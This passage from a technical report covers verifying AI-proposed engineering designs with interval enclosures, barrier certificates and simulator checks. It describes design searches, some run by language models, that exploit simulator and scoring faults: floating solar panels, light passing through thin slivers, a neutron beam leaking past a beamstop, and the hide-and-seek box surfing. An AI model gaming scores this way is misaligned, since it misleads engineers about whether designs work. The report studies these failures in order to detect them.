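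For z = 1.25, the exact solution, z/(1 − zt), gives a final x of 1.481, while the polynomial gives 1.445. The difference of 0.036 is within the limits.

Because z stays in the formula as a symbol, the program tracks how the outcome depends on the starting value. *Rigorous lower bounds for the domains of definition of extended generating functions* (2025) notes that Taylor models therefore largely avoid the wrapping effect and can follow large starting regions for a long time.

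### Proof in one direction only

If the enclosure doesn't touch the set of unsafe states, no condition in the range can make the design fail, at least in the model. Any overlap makes the result inconclusive, because it may contain only states the design can't reach. Suppose the specification had allowed bracket A an amplification of 20. A would pass, since its true maximum is 19.7, but the naive calculation gives a limit of 24.1 and the calculation with ten pieces gives 20.1, both above 20. Only the calculation with a hundred pieces would show that A passes.

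*Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) reports such false alarms with real drones. Each of eight drones repeatedly computed a box around all the positions and speeds it could have over the next four seconds, and sent it to the others by radio. If two boxes overlapped, the drones acted to avoid a collision. In one comparison, the boxes for two drones overlapped when the computer had a thousandth of a second for the calculation, but no longer touched when it had a twentieth of a second and could use shorter time steps.

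Competition results show how much wider than the true range an enclosure can be. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026) compares programs on nonlinear problems, including a model of enzyme reactions with seven quantities. From the widest starting range, the program JuliaReach produced a final interval for one quantity that was 0.031 wide, while DynIbex produced one that was 2.07 wide. Both intervals contain the true range, so at least 98% of the wider one was excess. DynIbex took 1,820 seconds, compared with 0.9 for JuliaReach.

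When a result is inconclusive, the engineer can split the range further or simulate individual conditions near the overlap to look for a real failure. A cautious screen rejects any design that is still undecided when the time runs out.

The guarantee also depends on the program having no bugs. Qian and Platzer found errors in two implementations of Taylor-model methods that could make their enclosures invalid. They propose that the program produce a proof with each enclosure, and that a much simpler program check the proof. Their checker is written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and has verified problems from the competition.

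This approach would be useful when people don't trust the AI system that proposes the designs. Unlike a search that finds no failures, an enclosure with a proof lets people check that there are none, even if the AI wrote the program that computed the enclosure. People would still have to make sure that the proof uses the right equations and covers the full operating range.

### Invariants and barrier certificates

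Some proofs don't require the program to follow the machine through time at all. Omohundro's example is a weight on a spring without friction. A simulator could compute its motion step by step, but the sum of its kinetic and potential energy never changes, and this limits the motion for as long as the spring lasts:

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

The energy of a weight on a spring is ½mv² + ½kx², where m is the mass, v the speed, k the stiffness of the spring and x the distance from the resting position. Suppose a 2-kilogram weight hangs on a spring with a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre. It starts within 3 centimetres of its resting position, moving at no more than 0.4 metres a second, so its energy is at most 0.25 joules. At the furthest point of a swing, all the energy is in the spring, so x can't exceed √(2 × 0.25/200) = 0.05 metres, or 5 centimetres. If the spring could be up to 20% softer, the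 limit would be 5.4 centimetres. The equations are the same as those for the idealised pendulum, whose boxes grew 480-fold in one swing.

A set that no run can leave once it is inside is an *invariant set*. A *barrier certificate* uses a function B of the state to separate the starting states from the unsafe ones. It has to meet three conditions:

1. B is zero or negative for every starting state.
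2. B is positive for every unsafe state.
3. B never increases as the machine moves.

A machine that meets all three conditions can't get from a starting state to an unsafe one. For the weight on the spring, B can be the energy minus 0.25 joules. The rate of change of B is v(ma + kx), where a is the acceleration. The equation of motion is ma = −kx, so the rate is zero and the third condition holds. It would also hold with friction, which would make the energy fall. But if a motor pushed the weight, B could increase, and the engineer would need a different function.

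A suitable B can save a lot of computing. In one of the competition's problems, three chemical concentrations always add up to one. Four programs spent between 25 and 6,432 seconds computing enclosures to show that the sum stayed nearly constant. The theorem prover KeYmaera X took 0.2 seconds to prove that the sum stayed exactly constant for all reaction rates, because the three rates of change cancel out. However, this proof does not show how high any one concentration might rise.

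Finding B is usually the hard part. A program called PRoTECT searches for polynomials that meet the three conditions. It took 4.4 seconds to prove that the enzyme model stays safe forever, although the competition only asked about the first 20 time units. For a different problem, Geretti and colleagues report that PRoTECT's certificate was valid only to within a small numerical tolerance, so an engineer would want to check it separately. Suggesting B is a good job for an AI system that people don't fully trust, because B can come from any source as long as someone can verify the conditions.

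Invariant sets also help with machines controlled by neural networks. Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, look for a set whose states all stay inside it after one step of the controller. Such sets can have awkward shapes, so they train a second neural network to transform the states so that the set becomes a box, then use a verification program to prove that no state leaves it. This worked for all 45 of their test systems, while a method they adapted from a related problem worked for none.

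### What the programs could handle in 2026

The table gives computing times from the 2026 competition for two of the leading programs, CORA and JuliaReach. The first three rows come from the category for linear systems, described in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026). The others come from the nonlinear category.

| System | Quantities in the state | CORA (seconds) | JuliaReach (seconds) |
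|---|---|---|---|
| Block of material cooling down | 125,000 | 1,193 | no result |
| Beam under a varying load | 2,000 | 68 | 869 |
| Car powertrain with loose gears | 51 | 227 | 0.009 |
| Car following a planned path | 10 | 152 | 32 |
| Enzyme reactions, widest range | 7 | 248 | 0.9 |
| Spacecraft approaching a station | 4 | 37 | 61 |
| Power grid with 14 connection points | 15, plus 27 linked quantities | 299 | no result |

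The linear systems are much larger, but a system with more quantities in its state is not necessarily harder to analyse. In the cooling block, only the temperature of a heated corner is uncertain, and it can be between 0.9 and 1.1. Because the model is linear, an engineer could get the range of outcomes from two ordinary runs, one at each extreme. However, neither program could handle a version with a million quantities.

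The beam is a better example of what enclosures add. One end is fixed, and a load of between 9,900 and 10,100 units pulls on the other. In the harder version, the load can vary between these limits in any pattern, including a rhythm that matches the beam's natural frequency. The enclosure covers all of these patterns, but random sampling might never produce that rhythm, just as random throttle settings never held the simulated car's accelerator down for 20 seconds.

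These times also depend on expert tuning. Althoff and colleagues point out that developers often tune their programs to each problem, which most users lack the time and knowledge to do. An engineer screening hundreds of AI-generated designs couldn't tune the program for each one. The competition therefore includes randomly generated linear systems that the developers haven't seen. CORA solved all six sizes, including one with 5,000 quantities in 27 seconds, while JuliaReach solved none with 500 or more.

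In the nonlinear category, CORA had to split the starting range of two coupled oscillators into 13 parts because its enclosure would otherwise have grown enormously. Programs are still improving, and *Verse* (2026) presents one that was faster and more precise than CORA and JuliaReach on several nonlinear problems.

Power grids are one of the more practical applications. Operators usually simulate a handful of scenarios, such as the loss of a generator, and check that frequency and voltage stay within limits. Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026), in *Power System CBFs*, instead computed zonotopes for a standard model of the New England grid with 39 connection points and ten generators. They assumed that demand would rise by 2% in 0.8 seconds, with a forecast error of up to 1%. In about eight minutes, the program proved that every generator would stay within 0.5 hertz of its normal frequency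 for the 2.5 seconds studied, with a margin of 0.4 hertz in the worst case.

This is a mild disturbance. Albustami and colleagues also simulated increases in demand of 15% and 20%, but voltages left the permitted band, so those cases could not have been proved safe. Their method doesn't cover devices that hit a hard limit, such as a valve that is already fully open, and preparing the equations for a grid with 140 connection points took too long to finish.

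Choosing the range was also difficult. The first range limited only how large and how abrupt changes in demand could be, which allowed demand to grow to thousands of times its normal level within 1.5 seconds. It was therefore replaced with a narrow band around the forecast, and the proof is valid only if demand stays within that band.

### Limits in theory and in practice

A *hybrid system* combines continuous change with sudden switches, as in a heater with a thermostat. In the 1990s, computer scientists proved that no program can decide, for every hybrid system, whether it can ever reach an unsafe state. Hybrid systems can simulate any computer program, with their continuous quantities serving as memory and their switches as instructions. A program that could decide this for every hybrid system could therefore determine whether any program will ever stop, which Alan Turing had proved impossible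 in 1936.

This rules out a perfect general method, but engineers can still prove things about particular machines. Omohundro makes this point about both software and physical systems, and argues that people can design systems to be verifiable. Drexler similarly advises choosing designs that people can analyse.

Computing all outcomes can be hard even for a linear machine. If some of its parameters are uncertain, such as a bracket's stiffness, its future states depend on the exponential of a matrix of intervals. *On the Exponentiation of Interval Matrices* (2009) proves that finding the tightest enclosure of this exponential is NP-hard, so the time needed probably grows explosively with the size of the matrix in the worst case. Practical programs compute a looser enclosure, which includes some values that cannot occur.

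Contact between parts is difficult to handle because some states in a set may have hit something while others have not. The program has to follow both groups, and each may split again at the next impact. One of the competition's linear problems has two gears that bounce off each other before they mesh. The problem has only four continuous quantities besides the total impact, but the result depends so strongly on the starting position that the organisers use a much smaller starting range than the original problem did. Engineers could cover the original range by splitting it into many small ones.

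Neither competition category includes fracture or turbulence. A growing crack adds new surfaces to a part, and a slight change in the material can change the crack's direction, so an enclosure would have to cover every path it might take. Turbulence is chaotic, so the true reachable set grows quickly, and no enclosure can be smaller than that set. A program that encloses every swirl in a jet engine's combustion chamber is therefore unlikely to prove that the thrust is steady. Ordinary flow simulations would at least show how much the thrust varies from run to run.

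### Extending single runs to their neighbourhoods

A third approach combines ordinary runs with a limit on how sensitive the outcome is to the conditions. If the outcome y changes by at most L for each unit of change in a condition x, then a run at x₀ also limits the outcome nearby:

|y(x) − y(x₀)| ≤ L |x − x₀|

For bracket B, the nominal run has an r² of 0.16 and an M of 1.19. Across B's range, M rises by at most 1.74 per unit of r², and r² differs from its nominal value by at most 0.082. M therefore can't exceed 1.19 + 1.74 × 0.082 = 1.33, so one run and one slope are enough to prove that B passes. For bracket A, the slope reaches 239 close to resonance, and the same calculation shows only that M is below about 81. The engineer would need many more runs for A, closely spaced near resonance.

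When the state changes over time, the distance between two runs can grow. A simple bound is

δ(t) ≤ δ₀e^(Lt)

where L now limits how strongly the rate of change depends on the state. This looks like the formula with the Lyapunov exponent, but it holds for every pair of runs in the region rather than on average. It is often far too pessimistic, and can allow for growth even when friction brings all the runs together. C2E2, one of the verification programs that Phillips and colleagues list, calculates tighter bounds from the machine's equations.

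DryVR, another program on their list, estimates the sensitivity from sample runs, so it can work with a simulator whose equations are hidden. Its guarantee is therefore only statistical. If every sample run missed the narrow range of speeds at which the pump in the earlier example shakes itself apart, the pump would look insensitive to changes in speed at every speed.

The number of runs also grows steeply with the number of uncertain conditions. Covering each condition with ten neighbourhoods takes 100 runs for two conditions and 10²⁰ for twenty. The table compares this approach with the others.

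| Method | Meaning of a clean result | Main cost | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | At most a small share of the range fails, with a stated confidence | Number of runs, which doesn't depend on the number of parameters | Any simulator |
| Enclosures | Nothing in the range fails during the simulated time | Grows with the size of the state, the width of the range and nonlinearity | Equations in a form the program supports |
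| Barrier certificates | Nothing in the range fails, often for unlimited time | Finding a suitable function | Equations, often polynomial ones |
| Single runs with proven sensitivity bounds | Nothing in the range fails during the simulated time | Number of runs, which grows steeply with the number of parameters | A simulator and a bound on sensitivity |

The last column is often decisive. Commercial simulators for stress and airflow usually return numbers rather than equations that an enclosure program could use. Engineers can write a simpler model, but it may leave out the effect that causes the failure, as the parachute model for Schiaparelli did. A proof about such a model may be less useful than 3,000 runs of a detailed simulator. One remedy, called *reachset conformance* and covered in a later section, is to widen the simple model's ranges until its enclosures contain the measured behaviour.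 Whether any proof about a model can guarantee safety in the physical world is disputed, as the report discusses later.

Engineers can choose a different method for each part of a machine. In a washing machine, an engineer could prove that the door stays locked while the drum turns, because the rules controlling the lock are simple. The movement of wet laundry in the drum is too complex for that, so the engineer would simulate a sample of cases.

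## Designs that succeed only in the simulator

Sampling a range, searching it for failures and enclosing its outcomes can only find faults that show up in the simulator. This matters more when an AI system has used the same simulator to find the design. Suppose the system simulates a thousand brackets and submits the one with the best score. Some brackets score well because they are good and others because the simulator's errors favour them, so picking the best score selects for both. If an engineer designs a bracket without using the simulator, a pass is stronger evidence that the bracket is good, because it was not selected for the simulator's errors.

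### Why the best score is usually too good

Suppose every pump bracket that the AI system proposes has a true amplification M of 6, above the limit of 5. The simulator's error varies from bracket to bracket, following a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. The table shows what happens when the system submits the bracket with the lowest simulated M.

| Brackets simulated | Average simulated M of the submitted bracket | Chance that it passes |
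|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 5.6 | 6.7% |
| 30 | 5.0 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 4.4 | over 99.9% |

With 30 brackets, the chance of a false pass is one half, even though no bracket works and the simulator is right on average.

Smith and Winkler's paper *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) gave this effect its name. The effect is weaker when the options differ more in true value, because the best one is then chosen more often. With three equally good options, the chosen option's estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the average excess is 0.54 and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. If they are three apart, the excess is only 0.07. The 0.54 and 0.07 figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to the paper, which originally gave 0.22 for options one standard deviation apart.

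Late in a search, an AI system often compares small variations of one design. Their true values are close together, so simulator errors have more influence on which one scores best, and the winner's score tends to be more inflated. But the simulator also tends to make similar errors about similar designs, which reduces this effect. A thousand near-copies therefore give the search fewer chances of a large error in a design's favour than a thousand unrelated designs would.

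Smith and Winkler recommend moving each estimate towards what seemed plausible beforehand. Suppose the brackets do differ, with true values of M that average 6 and also have a standard deviation of 0.5. The best guess for a bracket's true M is then halfway between 6 and its simulated M. A simulated value of 4.4 becomes 5.2, and the bracket fails. The engineer has to know how large the simulator's errors usually are to make this adjustment. The adjustment also works badly if a bug in the simulator can make a score almost arbitrarily good, because a bell curve doesn't account for errors of that kind.

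This can happen without an AI system deceiving anyone. The errors in the example are random, and the search program has no information about them. The same effect misleads people when they analyse data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examined 55 papers from the journal *Management Science* that used data to find better ways of making decisions. All but two estimated the benefit with a model fitted to data, a method that can produce large estimated gains where none exist.

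Searching longer can even lead to worse designs. *Fidelity Regret* (Flynn, 2026) studied genetic circuits, which are sets of genes that make a cell respond to signals in a chosen way. Language models proposed circuits and received scores from a simple simulator. Two more detailed simulators then scored the selected circuits from 0 for the best available circuit to 1 for the worst. One calculated how much a circuit slows the cell's growth, which the simple simulator ignores. By that measure, the selected circuits got worse as the search went on, from 0.558 to 0.674. The other calculated how clearly a circuit's "on" signal differs from its "off" signal. By that measure, the simple simulator's top-ranked circuit was also the best, and the score improved from 0.313 to 0.199. Both comparisons used the same circuits, so the longer search did harm only where the simple simulator ranked circuits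 wrongly.

Flynn also compared two language models. In 86.4% of runs, the stronger one found the circuit that scored highest in the less detailed simulator, against 60.0% for the weaker one. The stronger model's circuits were slightly worse in the detailed simulators, by 0.053. This difference is barely distinguishable from zero, but it suggests that better AI systems alone will not solve this problem.

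### Floating panels and invisible slivers

The errors in a real simulator are often systematic. The simulator may leave out part of the physics, and a search can find designs that depend on the omission.

A flat solar panel on a roof collects little light when the sun is low. Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026), in *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, used Google's AI tools to look for three-dimensional arrangements that do better. They started from another group's 2012 study, which proposed an open cube with solar cells on its floor and four walls. A language model wrote programs that generated shapes, a simulator computed how much energy each shape would collect in a day, and the model revised the more promising programs. Every six minutes of simulated daylight, the simulator traced a ray from each small patch of panel towards the sun to check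 whether another panel blocked it.

The first winning designs were about four times as good as a flat panel. Some of their panels hung in mid-air, where they caught sunlight while more light passed underneath. The simulator modelled light but not gravity, so it did not penalise floating panels. Google's coding agent Antigravity, working with a human expert, found the problem and wrote a patch. The patched program starts with the triangular panels that touch the ground and repeatedly adds every triangle that shares a corner with one already reached. It heavily penalises the design if any triangles are left over.

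The next winning designs contained slivers less than a millimetre wide and stacks of overlapping panels. The gaps between the panels were so small that the ray tracer, which calculates with rounded numbers, missed the panel in front. Simulated light therefore passed through that panel, and the program counted it again on the panel behind. A penalty for overlaps stopped this. Other designs had avoided shadows by having panels outside the permitted space, so the scoring program now enforces those limits too.

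After the patches, the best design was a box open to the south with a dividing wall in the middle. It collected 2,330.5 milliwatt-hours in a day, only 2.9% more than the open cube's 2,265.3 with the same panel area, so most of the apparent improvement over the cube had come from the simulator's faults. Both are about 2.3 times as good as a flat panel. Another design, the "Tilted Waffle", could use up to four times as much panel area as the cube, but it collected slightly less than the box.

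The remaining 2.9% lead also comes from a narrow test. Brenner and colleagues simulated only direct sunlight on a single day, 21 June, in Boston. At noon that day, the sun is 19 degrees from vertical, and the Tilted Waffle's partitions lean south by exactly 19 degrees. In late December, the noon sun in Boston is about 66 degrees from vertical. The researchers chose one day as an illustration, but anyone who wanted to build the box would have to simulate the rest of the year, and the 2.9% lead could easily disappear.

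The fix for floating panels is also incomplete. Two panels that meet at a single corner count as connected, and the simulator doesn't model wind, which could blow them apart.

### High scores for very little design

A search can also exploit the way a program turns simulated results into a score. *NeutronGym* (Ding and Do, 2026) presents a set of tasks in which AI systems design neutron instruments, which scientists use to study materials by firing neutrons at them. A standard simulator called McStas traces the neutrons through each instrument. Before relying on the scores, Ding and Do attacked their own system and found nine ways to score without designing anything. Their list also includes faults that penalised good designs, such as a rule that failed correct instruments because it confused two detectors.

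One task was to get as many neutrons as possible to scatter off a sample and reach a detector. A small plate called a beamstop blocks the neutrons that fly straight through. Opening the instrument's two pinholes as wide as possible let the direct beam leak around the beamstop, and the scoring program counted those neutrons as scattered ones. One such design scored 11,992 times its target. The leak had also corrupted the targets, because 22 of the 35 stored "best designs" relied on it. Ding and Do added a geometric check that rejects these designs before the simulation starts.

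Another fault was in the tasks rather than the simulator. In one family of tasks, the AI system had to choose the dimensions and coating of a neutron guide, a mirrored channel that carries neutrons to the sample. Training raised the pass rate of Qwen3-8B, a small language model, from 18.0% to 98.7%. Ding and Do then tried a simple rule, without AI, that copied two limits from the prompt into the design, and it passed 96.3% of the tasks. The guides met their targets in simulation, so these were not false passes in the usual sense, but the high pass rate gave almost no information about whether the model could design a guide.

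Ding and Do replaced this family with one in which the beam must match a hidden design's beam to within 5%, so the prompt no longer reveals the answer. Training raised the model's pass rate on 300 new tasks from 11.3% to 76.7% (230 tasks). McStas draws its neutrons at random, and each task used a fixed *seed*, the number that determines the random sequence. When Ding and Do regraded the 230 passing designs with three new seeds, 80% passed all three times, 5% failed all three times, and the rest had mixed results.

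Most of the failures were close to the 5% limit, so these designs were only slightly off. An engineer could avoid most of them by requiring a margin larger than the simulation's random noise. The same problem affected a target that Ding and Do had set with an ordinary optimisation program. They based the target on the best of 30 noisy results, and the design that produced that result fell short of the target when simulated with a fresh seed.

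### How much of a gain survives a better model

In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve a magnesium stent, a small mesh tube that holds a blood vessel open. Surgeons squeeze a stent onto a balloon, move it into place and inflate the balloon to open the stent. The metal strains most at the bends in the mesh, and this stent has 60 of them. The goal was to lower the strain in the most strained tenth of the bends without making the opened stent narrower, using more metal or letting it shorten too much. GPT-6 Astra could change about 1,650 values in the computer model of the stent and run up to 15 simulations of about two hours each.

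The two-hour model saves time by simulating only the stent's expansion. It leaves out crimping, the squeezing that comes first and bends the metal in the opposite direction. A more detailed model, which GPT-6 Astra was not shown, includes crimping and the gradual build-up of damage, and takes 17 to 39 hours per run. Its developer used it to compare the original stent with one of GPT-6 Astra's early designs, which had 25% less strain than the original in the two-hour model.

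By the same measure of strain, the new design was 14% better than the original in the detailed model, so a little over half of the gain remained. The most strained bend had 24% less strain, and the most damaged spot had 63% less damage at full expansion. But the detailed model also showed drawbacks that the two-hour model could not have. Crimping took about 16% more force, and the tips of facing bends touched when the stent was fully crimped. The strain was also spread more widely, so 8.6% of the metal passed the point at which tiny holes start to merge, compared with 7.0% in the original.

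The optimizer's curse may not account for the whole drop from 25% to 14%. The detailed model included crimping and used a different magnesium alloy, so a design made without the two-hour model might also have lost some of its advantage. The comparison also covers only one design. GPT-6 Astra later produced another with 32% less strain in the two-hour model, but nobody tested it in the detailed model.

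Starostina and colleagues also ran Tosca, a conventional optimisation program that reshapes a part to reduce stress. Tosca has no language model and cannot intend to mislead anyone. Starting from the original stent, it lowered its own stress target by 39%, but strain built up in small areas beside the links and supports that it was not allowed to change. The strain there reached about 2.7 times the highest value in the data used to model the metal. Beyond that value, the model keeps stress constant however far the metal stretches, so further strain does not worsen a design's score on a stress target.

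Some designs are so unlike familiar cases that a simulator produces no answer for them. In *WingBench*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had AI agents and ordinary optimisation programs design aircraft wings. A neural network predicted a wing's performance in about a second, while a full airflow simulation took roughly 30 hours of processor time. Of 6,629 requests for a full simulation, 4,009 returned no score, usually because the program couldn't divide the space around the wing into a usable mesh or the airflow calculation failed. The neural network was trained only on successful simulations, and it often predicted excellent performance for wings of the kind that failed.

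One optimisation program searched with the neural network alone, then sent the 32 wings it rated highest for full simulation. It did this ten times for wings under a light load, and none of the 320 simulations returned a score. Under a medium load, 26% did. A version that adjusted its later proposals after each full simulation got a score 77% of the time under the medium load. A failed simulation gives no evidence that a wing would fly well, although it doesn't prove that the wing would fly badly. A screen that tests designs across a range of conditions should therefore count a crashed run as a failure. Otherwise, a design could pass because the simulator broke down in the hardest conditions.

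### An old problem and an early remedy

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems finding solutions that surprised their developers, drawn from the work of more than 100 researchers. Several involve simulators. In a game of hide-and-seek, the seekers learned to stand on a box and "surf" it over the hiders' walls, because the simulated physics let them push themselves along without touching the ground. The hiders learned to remove ramps by forcing them through the corner of the playing area. Another program practised the video game *Doom* inside a neural network that imitated the game. It learned to move in a way that stopped the imitation monsters from firing, which would have been no help in the real game.

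These cases show that such exploits occur with many kinds of AI and many kinds of simulator. Dharna and colleagues chose the cases because they were surprising, so we can't use them to estimate how often such exploits happen.

Similar failures can happen without a simulator. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary program to configure a real circuit board to produce a steady signal at 25,000 cycles a second. The winning circuit scored almost perfectly but did not produce a stable signal of its own. It had become a radio receiver, with tracks on the board acting as an antenna for signals from nearby computers.

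By then, researchers had tried to prevent this kind of accident by varying the conditions during the search. In the 1990s, Nick Jakobi used very simple, noisy simulations to evolve programs for controlling robots. He separated the features that a robot would need in the real world from those that were side effects of how the simulation worked. He varied the first kind slightly from trial to trial to allow for modelling errors, and the second kind so much that a program that depended on them would fail. Programs that did well anyway could work on real robots.

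Adrian Thompson and Layzell applied a similar idea to electronic circuits. Thompson had earlier evolved a circuit on a single chip that depended on that chip's peculiarities and on a narrow temperature range. Thompson and Layzell therefore defined an *operational envelope*, a set of conditions such as temperature and supply voltage, and tested each candidate on several chips in different parts of it. The envelope is much like an operating range, but they used it to guide the search as well as to judge the result.

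Varying conditions during the search makes designs less likely to rely on accidents of the simulator, but only those someone thought to vary. Jakobi's method works only if people can tell which features of a simulation are side effects. For example, people won't vary gravity if they don't realise that a solar simulator leaves it out.

### What a range screen catches and what it misses

For each set of conditions, the simulated outcome is the true outcome plus an error:

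simulated outcome = y(x, p) + e(x, p)

where x is the starting state and p the parameters. How much a range screen helps depends on how the error e changes over the range.

Suppose a bracket has a true M of 6 in three conditions, and the limit is 5. It passes only if the error is below −1 in all three. With a standard deviation of 0.5, as before, the chance of this is 2.3% in one condition. If the errors in the three conditions are independent, the chance of passing all three is about one in 85,000. But if the error is the same in every condition, the chance is still 2.3%, even if 3,000 conditions are simulated.

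A range screen is good at catching designs that rely on one particular condition. Simulating the whole year would show whether the solar box is better than the cube only in June. Moving the evolved radio to another building, away from the computers it was picking up, would probably have revealed that it relied on them. The screen misses flaws that are present under every condition. Panels that float in the simulator do so on every day of the year, and the direct neutron beam leaks past the beamstop at every wavelength an engineer might try. The screen also misses any effect that the simulator leaves out completely, such as the pulsing of Schiaparelli's parachute.

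Choosing designs cautiously can help little if the simulator is faulty. Flynn tried several pessimistic ways of choosing a genetic circuit, including one based on the worst 5% of results across varied versions of the simpler simulator. Out of 608 choices, 61 were better than the ordinary choice, 137 were worse and 410 made no difference. The variation in a circuit's score between versions was almost unrelated to how badly it did in the more detailed simulators. The simpler simulator ignores growth, so changing its parameters can't reveal that a circuit slows growth.

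The slivers in the solar study would pass on any date because they rely on rounding, not the sun's position. An engineer can catch many such designs by varying the time step, the mesh and the precision of the arithmetic along with the physical conditions. Interval arithmetic could also help, because a ray tracer that used it correctly would have to allow for the possibility that a panel blocked the ray.

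### Comparing the remedies

The table shows which checks would probably expose five of the faults described above. "Withheld conditions" are parts of the operating range that the AI system could not use during its search.

| Fault | Withheld conditions | Fresh seeds | Changed mesh or precision | Second solver | Conservation check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design suits only one day in June | Yes | No | No | No | No |
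| Design passes because of random noise | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes | Usually | No |
| Light passes through slivers | No | No | Usually | Usually | If the excess is large |
| Panels float | No | No | No | Only if it models gravity | No |
| Scoring program counts the direct neutron beam | No | No | No | No | No |

Rerunning a design with fresh random seeds is the quickest remedy, since one simulated run of a neutron instrument takes about 33 milliseconds. This helps only if the simulator uses random numbers, and it catches only designs that scored well by chance.

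Changing the mesh is almost as easy to try. For the stent with 32% less strain, Starostina and colleagues made the struts a thousandth of a millimetre thinner, too small a change to matter, and built a new mesh. The strain score rose only from 0.1085 to 0.1088, compared with 0.1604 for the original stent, so the gain did not depend on the particular mesh. Tosca's best result, a 14% improvement to one of GPT-6 Astra's designs, depended on its mesh a little more, falling to 12% on new meshes.

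Conservation checks use laws of physics that hold for every design. In a neutron instrument, the number of neutrons reaching a detector can't exceed the brightness of the source multiplied by the detector's area, the range of directions it accepts and the range of wavelengths. Ding and Do reject any design that exceeds this limit by more than 10%. The check needs no reference design or second simulator, but random noise can make it reject a legitimate design. One such design scored 1.14 times the limit when the detector had counted only 250 neutrons, and 0.99 times the limit with ten times as many neutrons in the simulation. For the solar panels, a similar check could compare the energy they absorb with the sunlight that enters the space they occupy. It would catch slivers if the simulator counted enough of their light twice, but not floating panels, which don't violate conservation of energy.

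Testing on conditions withheld from the search protects against a design that fits only the cases the search used. Each revised design needs a fresh set of withheld conditions, as with the final random sample described earlier.

A second solver is usually the most expensive remedy, but it can expose the widest range of errors. Engineers can save money by using it only on the best candidates. Flynn found that spending about a third of the computing budget on re-scoring the top circuits in a better simulator cut the average excess loss from 0.305 to 0.016. Using the better simulator for the whole search gave a higher loss, 0.034, because the same budget allowed fewer trials. Flynn chose the one-third share using the same data, so the advantage may be smaller elsewhere.

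Choosing the winner by its score in the second solver brings back the optimizer's curse on a smaller scale. If the AI system submits ten equally good finalists, the winner's score will be about 1.5 standard deviations too good on average. It is safer to choose one design first and use the second solver only to accept or reject it. Two solvers can also share a mistake, especially if both rely on the same material data. Finding such a mistake requires measuring real objects.

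None of the five checks would catch the leaking neutron beam, because the simulator calculated the neutrons' paths correctly. The fault was in the scoring rule, so a second solver using the same rule would have given the same absurd score. Engineers therefore also need to look at the winning design and ask why it scores so well. For example, anyone who looked at a drawing of the first solar structures could have seen that nothing was holding the panels up.

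## Testing the simulator against measurements

Because two solvers can share a mistake, engineers also have to compare the simulator with real objects. If a prediction and a measurement disagree, the simulator may be using the wrong equations, solving the right ones badly, or starting from the wrong inputs. Smyl (2025), in *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation*, writes this as

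total error ≈ structural error + parameter error + numerical error

Structural error comes from the equations, which may leave out friction, for example. Parameter error comes from inputs such as a spring stiffness that is 10% too high. Numerical error comes from coarse meshes, long time steps and rounding.

Errors in a simulation can cancel each other. Suppose a real bracket bends by 1.2 millimetres. The simulator ignores the give in the bolts, which lowers its answer by 0.1 millimetres, but someone has entered too low a stiffness for the steel, which raises it by the same amount. The result is right for this bracket but too high for the next one, which has welded ends and no bolts. Engineers can't detect this from a single comparison with a measurement, so they try to check the numerical part of the simulator on its own first.

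### Checking that the program solves its equations

Code verification usually means solving a problem with a known exact answer on finer and finer meshes. For example, in the belt that turns a washing machine's drum, the stretch between two pulleys vibrates much like a guitar string. The formula for an ideal string gives an exact natural frequency, here 50 hertz. A simple simulator divides the belt into equal segments and puts all the mass at the joints between them.

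| Segments | Computed frequency (hertz) | Error (hertz) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.72 | 1.28 |
| 8 | 49.68 | 0.32 |
| 16 | 49.92 | 0.08 |

In theory, this method's error is proportional to the square of the segment length, and halving the segments did cut the error to a quarter each time. If the error had only halved, or had levelled off at half a hertz, the program would probably contain a mistake, even though 49.5 hertz might look accurate enough.

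Most real designs have no exact answer to compare with, but we can estimate one from the same pattern. Each refinement removes three quarters of the remaining error, so the error left after the last step is about a third of the last change. Adding that third to the last result gives an estimate of 49.92 + (49.92 − 49.68)/3 = 50.00.

Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026), in *Reliability by Architecture*, ran a test of this kind on GEOS, which simulates underground fluids and rock. They used a textbook problem in which a load squeezes water out of a porous layer. With 80 cells and time steps of at most a sixteenth of a second, the largest error they found was about 1.1%. This result applies to one fluid in a layer without faults. They have not yet shown that the results of their more complicated simulations, with carbon dioxide, brine and faults, converge as the mesh gets finer.

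Validation compares the simulator's predictions with measurements of real belts. It is needed because none of the above shows that a drive belt behaves like a guitar string. A real belt is thick and resists bending, so it might vibrate at 52 hertz however many segments the simulator uses.

### When the equations leave something out

When a simulator's results don't match measurements, an engineer may adjust the inputs until the results fit. This fixes the problem if the inputs were wrong, but it usually hides the problem if the equations leave out a physical effect.

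Suppose a simulator treats the rubber stop on a swinging arm as an ordinary spring, with a force of k newtons per millimetre of compression. Real rubber stiffens as it compresses, and the true force is 100x + 4x³ newtons at a compression of x millimetres. The engineer measures the force at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 millimetres and fits k to the results by least squares, which gives about 171. At 5 millimetres, the simulated force is only 14% too low. At 10 millimetres, the simulator predicts 1,712 newtons, but the true force is 5,000.

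Simulating a range of stiffness doesn't help much. Varying k by 20% either way gives a simulated force of about 1,370 to 2,050 newtons at 10 millimetres, which is far from the real force. To match the real stop at every compression from 1 to 10 millimetres, k would have to range from 104 to 500, and the forecast at 10 millimetres would then range from 1,040 to 5,000 newtons. Even that range of k would not reproduce the real force at 12 millimetres. Schiaparelli's engineers had a worse problem, because no value of any input could make their simulated parachute pulse.

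In 2001, the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed giving the missing physics its own term:

measurement = simulator(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

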